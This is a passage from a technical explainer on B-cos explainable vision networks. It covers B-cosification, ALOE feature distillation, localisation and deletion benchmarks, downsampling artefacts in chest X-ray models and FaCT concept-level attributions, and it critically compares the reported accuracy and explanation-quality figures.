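| Model | Conventional | v2, from scratch | B-cosified | Epochs to match v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 29 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 46 |
| ResNet-50, stronger weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 10 |
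| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 18 |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 10 |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 10 |
| ViT_C-B | 76.8% | 77.1% | 76.7% | never |
| ViT_C-L | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | never |

With B-cosification, ViT-S matched v2's accuracy 9 times faster than v2's 90 epochs of training. For DenseNet-121, Arya and colleagues report a speed-up of 4.7 times in one place and 5.0 in another. Across the twelve models they tested, B-cosified models were on average 2.5 points more accurate than those trained from scratch. The ten that matched v2's accuracy did so 5.2 times faster on average.

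These speed-ups don't count the conventional network's original training, which is reasonable when someone else has already released the network. But leaving it out complicates the accuracy comparison, because a B-cosified model has had that training plus up to 90 more epochs. The extra training may partly explain why five of the twelve models beat even the conventional networks they started from.

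The ViT-Ti result helps explain v2's largest gap. A B-cos transformer of this size can reach 69.3%, so small B-cos transformers aren't inherently limited to 60%. Either they are hard to train from scratch, or they benefit from the activation functions and unnormalised weights that B-cosification keeps.

Fine-tuning can also make a strong network lose much of what it has learned. The better ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.3%, below the 79.5% that v2 reached when trained from scratch with the 600-epoch recipe. This problem matters more for foundation models, large general-purpose networks that people reuse for many tasks, because they are valuable for what they learned from huge datasets.

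### Copying a foundation model's features

*Align Once to Explain* (Maser, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called ALOE. Like B-cosification, ALOE makes a B-cos copy of a trained vision transformer. But it trains the copy (the student) to reproduce the features of the fixed original (the teacher), instead of fine-tuning the copy on labelled images.

For each unlabelled image, the first term of the loss is 1 minus the cosine between the student's and teacher's final representations. A second term makes the same comparison token by token at one third, two thirds and the full depth of the network. A third term keeps the overall size of each layer's weights close to the teacher's, which stops them from growing out of control in long runs. Students trained to match only the final representation averaged 75.5% accuracy over a set of classification tasks. Adding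 the three token-by-token comparisons raised the average to 85.4%.

Maser and colleagues then freeze the student and train a single linear layer on its features for each task. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for three ViT-B teachers: one trained on labelled images, Google's SigLIP2 (trained on images and their captions) and Meta's DINOv3 (trained on images alone). The B-cosification column gives two figures because the main results and the appendix differ.

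| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | ALOE | B-cosification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 80.7% | 81.0% | 71.8% or 77.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 84.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% or 75.1% |
| DINOv3 | 84.3% | 83.8% | 78.9% or 73.6% |

ALOE stays within about half a point of the teacher in both sets of results. Its lead over B-cosification is less certain because, for the supervised model, it is 9.2 points in the main results but 3.5 in the appendix.

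The conference abstract of *Align Once to Explain* also gives a 6.6-point lead over a fully supervised B-cos ViT-B, which matches the difference from v2's 74.4%. Most of this lead comes from a better teacher. ALOE's supervised teacher is 5.4 points above the conventional ViT-B that Böhle and colleagues trained, which reached 75.3%.

Small models lose much less accuracy than they did in v2. A student of the DINOv3 ViT-S scores 77.7%, 0.9 points below its teacher, whereas the v2 ViT-S was 5.2 points below its baseline. The most accurate student, a large SigLIP2 model, reaches 88.4%, compared with 88.6% for its teacher. It scores about eight points higher than the best v2 model, though again the teacher's training accounts for much of the difference.

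Maser and colleagues report that ALOE comes close to the teacher's results with only about 3 million images and 40 epochs. When they cut the SigLIP2 student's training set from 15 million images to 150,000, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 83.3%. They call the method 100 to 1,000 times more data-efficient than training from scratch, but this counts only the images used for copying, not the roughly 10 billion the SigLIP2 teacher had already learned from.

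The student copies some abilities less well than others. SigLIP2 told aircraft models apart with 75.5% accuracy and its student with 70.1%, even though the student's average over ten datasets was only 1.2 points lower. Depth estimation was also less accurate. DINOv3's estimates were within 25% of the true distance for 87% of pixels, compared with 79% for its student and 65% for B-cosification.

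## Reading the explanations and testing them

### The released models

Generating a B-cos explanation takes only a few lines of code. Böhle and colleagues distribute a Python package called bcos, and their trained models also load through torch.hub, PyTorch's model-sharing service. Each model has its own image preprocessing and an `.explain()` method, which takes an image and returns the predicted class and a picture of the explanation.

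The collection contains 26 B-cos models trained on ImageNet: 18 CNNs from the VGG, ResNet, ResNeXt, DenseNet and ConvNeXt families, four ViTs and four ViT_Cs. It also includes the eight conventional transformers used as baselines, so users can run the B-cos and conventional versions of a ViT on the same image.

The code has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The weights are more restricted, because the models derive from ImageNet, whose terms allow only non-commercial use of the dataset. According to the documentation, users are responsible for checking whether they may use the weights for their purpose.

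### Getting W(x) out of backpropagation

The ordinary gradient of a B-cos network isn't W(x), so the models have an explanation mode in which backpropagation must treat the cosine factors as constants. The gradient of a class's logit is then exactly that class's row of W(x).

For the example neuron from earlier, holding the cosine factor at 0.6 changes the derivatives from (0.984, −0.288) to (0.6, 0), the effective weight.

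Other multipliers that depend on the image also have to stay fixed, such as the standard deviation in a LayerNorm layer and the attention weights in an attention layer. MaxOut and ReLU need no change, since their gradients already pass only through the active unit.

A B-cos explanation for one class takes one forward and one backward pass. Böhle and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients with 50 steps and LIME with 500 altered copies of each image. LIME is a post-hoc method that fits a simple model to the network's responses.

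### Drawing the explanation

The coloured pictures show only the weights in W(x), not the photograph. Böhle and colleagues first discard every pixel whose contribution to the class, summed over the six channels, is zero or negative. For each remaining pixel, they rescale the weights of each colour channel and its inverse to sum to 1, and use the rescaled red, green and blue weights as the pixel's colour. For example, weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 for red, green and blue, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.15 for their inverses, give red 0.75, green 0.25 and blue 0.25, which is a brick red.

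The length of the weight vector, about 0.47 in the example, sets the pixel's opacity. The drawing code divides this length by the 99.9th percentile of the lengths across the image and caps the result at 1. If the 99.9th percentile were a length of 0.95, the example pixel would be about half transparent. In a 224×224 image, only about 50 pixels reach full opacity.

These pictures hide the negative contributions, which the contribution map must include to sum to the logit. Their opacity also reflects the size of the weights, not the size of the contributions. A user needs the map itself to account exactly for a score.

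The maps can also explain why a network gives two classes similar scores. In one example from Böhle and colleagues, a B-cos network gave a bird photograph separate probabilities of 97.6% for goldfinch and 94.1% for bunting. Subtracting the bunting map from the goldfinch map gives a map of the difference between the two scores. Positive regions favour goldfinch, negative ones favour bunting, and features that support both equally cancel out. Böhle and colleagues found that several ambiguous images did contain evidence for both of the most likely classes.

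The same drawing method works for features inside the network. In layer 87 of a DenseNet-121, Böhle and colleagues found features that responded to bicycle wheels, red bird beaks and faces with headgear, across changes in colour, size and pose. Some features were less expected. One neuron in the 2022 DenseNet consistently responded to text in or on top of the image, such as watermarks, across the 500 images that activated it most strongly. Those images came from only a fraction of the ImageNet classes, so a watermark helps to predict the label.

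### The grid pointing game

To measure how well the maps locate the right evidence, Böhle and colleagues use the grid pointing game from their 2021 work on dynamic linear networks. They arrange nine images of different classes in a 3×3 grid, give the grid to the network as a single image, and compute a map for each class. The localisation score is the share of a map's positive attribution that falls on the image of its class. A map with evenly spread attribution would score 11%.

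They built 500 such grids from images that the model classified correctly and with the most confidence. The test relies on the network processing each image in the grid much as it would process the image alone. This is reasonable for CNNs because their filters are local. A transformer's attention reaches across the whole grid, so for ViTs they used 2×2 grids and moved a 224-pixel window over them in steps of 112 pixels. A map that spread attribution evenly would score 25% on this easier version, so the ViT scores are not comparable with the CNN scores.

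The table compares the B-cos maps with Integrated Gradients, applied both to the same B-cos model and to its conventional counterpart.

| Model | Epochs | B-cos map | Integrated Gradients, B-cos model | Integrated Gradients, conventional model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11 | 90 | 85.6% | 59.2% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 90 | 91.3% | 57.7% | 27.4% |
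| DenseNet-161 | 90 | 93.4% | 46.3% | 24.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 600 | 86.2% | 45.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 600 | 85.3% | 41.1% | 29.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 600 | 81.4% | 46.2% | 26.8% |
| ViT-B (2×2) | 90 | 74.6% | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| ViT_C-B (2×2) | 90 | 86.5% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

For CNNs trained with the short recipe, the contribution maps score between 85.6% and 93.4%, 26 to 49 points above Integrated Gradients on the same models. Both explanations are complete in a B-cos ResNet, but the contribution map finds the right image much more reliably, which helps to choose between them.

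Part of the improvement comes from the network rather than from W(x). Integrated Gradients scores 26.9% on a conventional ResNet-50 and 57.5% on the B-cos version, so B-cos training also makes a post-hoc method more accurate at this task. GradCAM, which weights the network's late feature maps by their importance for a class, came closer to the B-cos maps but still scored below them, and its heatmaps are coarse. Böhle and colleagues point out that GradCAM explains only the classification head, which is one layer out of 121 in a DenseNet-121.

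The networks trained with the longer, 600-epoch recipe were more accurate but had lower localisation scores. ResNet-152's score fell from 91.3% to 85.3% and ResNet-50's from 90.2% to 86.2%. Choosing a model by ImageNet accuracy alone would therefore not give the best explanations. The recipe also changed the augmentation, batch size and training resolution, so the drop can't be attributed to longer training alone. ConvNeXt-Tiny has the lowest localisation score of any v2 CNN, at 69.6%, and the largest loss of accuracy.

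The ViTs score between 69.8% and 74.6%. Adding four convolutional layers, as the ViT_Cs do, raises the score to about 87%. Böhle and colleagues suggest that these layers give attention more meaningful features, making it less likely to mix patches that look alike but belong to different objects. Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, scores exactly the same as a uniform map because it produces the same map for every class.

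### What the grid test leaves open

A map can score 100% no matter where in the correct image its attribution falls. Böhle and colleagues found that in some photographs of gondolas and golf carts, the weights aligned with the background as well as the object. The score would not reveal this, because the background is in the same grid cell as the object. A method that outlined the named object would also score well, even if it had no connection to the network's computation.

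Even a faithful map can lose points on this test. If a husky in one cell raises the model's score for "wolf", the map for "wolf" should show it, but the localisation score counts that contribution as an error. Böhle and colleagues found that localisation improved when they kept only the 11,300 or so pixels with the largest contributions, about 2.5% of the grid. This fits the idea that the main evidence is in the right place and many of the misplaced contributions are small.

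The grids use the model's most confident correct predictions, so the scores also provide little evidence about how well the maps account for its mistakes, which are often what people want explained. No one looked at the maps as part of the test, so it can't show that people understand them.

### A deletion test from another group

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divided each image into patches, deleted them one at a time and recorded how far the correct class's logit fell. They then ranked the patches once by this fall and once by the total attribution in each patch, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

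Deleting a patch makes an image unusual, and a network may react to that instead of the missing content. To prevent this, in a comparison of 23 attribution methods, every network was first fine-tuned on a mixture of intact images and images with one random patch missing. The comparison included two inherently explainable networks, a B-cos ResNet-50 and BagNet-33, which classifies small image regions separately. These gave significantly more correct attributions than the standard networks.

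This tests something that completeness doesn't guarantee. The example neuron assigns contributions of 1.8 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 1.8 to 0, which matches its contribution. But setting x₂ to zero raises the output to 3, because the remaining input aligns with the weight vector. The contribution of 0 doesn't reflect this increase, though the contributions still rank the two inputs correctly. A ranking test therefore supports using the maps to find the most influential regions, but not to predict how much the score would change.

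The benchmark can't measure detail within a patch, and it doesn't account for combinations of patches, which matter when either of two features would be enough for a classification. It also evaluates fine-tuned copies of the models, although fine-tuning barely changed the B-cos ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images (75.9% before, 75.8% after). Good attributions evidently don't make a network robust to missing information, since the fine-tuned B-cos model classified only 38.3% of images correctly with the most damaging patches deleted, compared with 54.0% for the conventional ResNet-50.

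### Grid patterns and chest X-rays

Explanations from different B-cos architectures generally highlight the same regions, but those from a ResNet-152 and a ResNeXt-50 contain a distracting regular grid, which Böhle and colleagues attribute to downsampling. Explanations from ViTs are much sparser than those from CNNs, with the evidence scattered over separate spots, while those from ViT_C models are more coherent.

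*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri et al., 2025) traces the grid to convolutions with a stride of two, which keep only every second output in each direction. If the features contain finer detail than the remaining outputs can represent, the excess appears as a false repeating pattern, an effect called aliasing. This pattern alters both the dot products and the cosine factors in later layers, and so becomes part of W(x). The grid in the explanation therefore accurately reflects the network's computation, and removing it requires changing the network.

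B-cos v2 tries two remedies that replace strided downsampling. BlurPool blurs the features before discarding any of them. ASAP converts the features into frequencies, removes those too high for the smaller grid and converts the rest back. Both are used with an ordinary convolution that has a stride of one.

The researchers tested the modified networks on two sets of chest X-rays in which boxes mark the signs of disease. One measure, which they call precision, is the share of a map's positive attribution that falls inside the boxes. They also measure overlap by keeping only the pixels above half the map's maximum and dividing the area these share with the boxes by the total area that either covers. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 that detects pneumonia.

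| Network | Map | Precision | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | GradCAM | 16.3% | 4.4% |
| B-cos | B-cos map | 24.1% | 4.7% |
| B-cos | GradCAM | 17.6% | 17.3% |
| B-cos with BlurPool | B-cos map | 20.1% | 10.6% |
| B-cos with BlurPool | GradCAM | 14.8% | 15.7% |
| B-cos with ASAP | B-cos map | 21.1% | 9.6% |
| B-cos with ASAP | GradCAM | 15.2% | 22.9% |

Both remedies doubled the overlap of the B-cos maps but lowered their precision. Even so, GradCAM had more overlap than the B-cos maps on all 18 B-cos networks in the study, which covered four architectures. The B-cos maps were more precise than GradCAM on every network, but HiResCAM, a related method, was more precise than the B-cos maps on four of them.

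The overlap measure probably favours smooth maps, because it counts only pixels above half the maximum. GradCAM produces broad blobs, so a large area stays above that threshold. A detailed B-cos map may have a few very strong pixels, which leave almost everything else below it. Precision has no such threshold. GradCAM's broad region may be more useful to a clinician who wants to know roughly where to look, but it doesn't account for the whole score.

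Arya and colleagues conclude that their B-cos explanations outperform GradCAM and the related method LayerCAM, but the result depends on the comparison. In the pneumonia ResNet-50, the corrected B-cos maps beat GradCAM on the conventional network. In a ConvNeXt-Base trained for the same task, GradCAM on the conventional network has an overlap of 18.7%, while the B-cos maps reach at most 2.1%. The boxes mark where radiologists saw disease, so a low overlap could mean that the network relies on something else and the map correctly shows this.

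Removing the artefacts can make the classifier worse. Accuracy on pneumonia fell from 80.5% to 79.2% with BlurPool and 79.9% with ASAP. On the second dataset, which has 14 kinds of finding, the ResNet-50's mean average precision (a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones) fell from 53.5% to about 48% with either method.

### From pixels to shared concepts

A contribution map covers one image and shows where the evidence is, but not what the network recognised there. If a network mistakes basketball for volleyball, the maps for both classes may highlight the players and the ball without showing the reason for the mistake. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer of concepts shared across all images and classes.

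The method inserts a sparse autoencoder partway through a trained B-cos network, whose weights stay fixed. The autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 features, called concepts, and rewrites the activations at each position as a combination of at most 8, 16 or 32 of them. The later layers receive only the rewritten activations, so the class scores depend entirely on the concepts.

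The B-cos layers after the autoencoder act as a matrix for any given image, and so do the layers before it. The encoder has no bias terms. Two exact sums follow:

logit = sum of the contributions of all concepts

activation of a concept = sum of the contributions of all pixels

In one example, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". A user can see which pixels activated that concept, then look at other images that activate it strongly to work out what it represents. In the basketball image that the network classified as volleyball, concepts resembling a ball, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs contributed to both classes, while others contributed to only one.

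The sums are exact for the new network, which differs slightly from the original because the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the activations perfectly. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than three points in every architecture and layer tested. To check that the contributions matter, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance. The logit and the accuracy fell faster when they ranked concepts by FaCT's contributions than when they used approximate importance measures from earlier work. In one early layer, much of the fall came from deleting a few concepts that contribute to every decision, but FaCT's ranking still did better when they left those concepts in.

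They also asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable the concepts were on a five-point scale, using the ten images that activated each concept most. The volunteers found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than individual channels of an ordinary B-cos network. Showing the contribution maps beside the images raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point. However, the published plot of this comparison covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the maps, and some low scores would rise on a second rating anyway. The volunteers judged whether a concept had a recognisable meaning, but weren't asked to predict the network's decisions or find its errors.

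FaCT can calculate exactly how much a concept added to a score, but a person still has to judge from examples what the concept is. An automatic labelling tool named the ball and jersey concepts "balls" and "jerseys", but it labelled the people in shirts "rugby" and the limbs "flexible".
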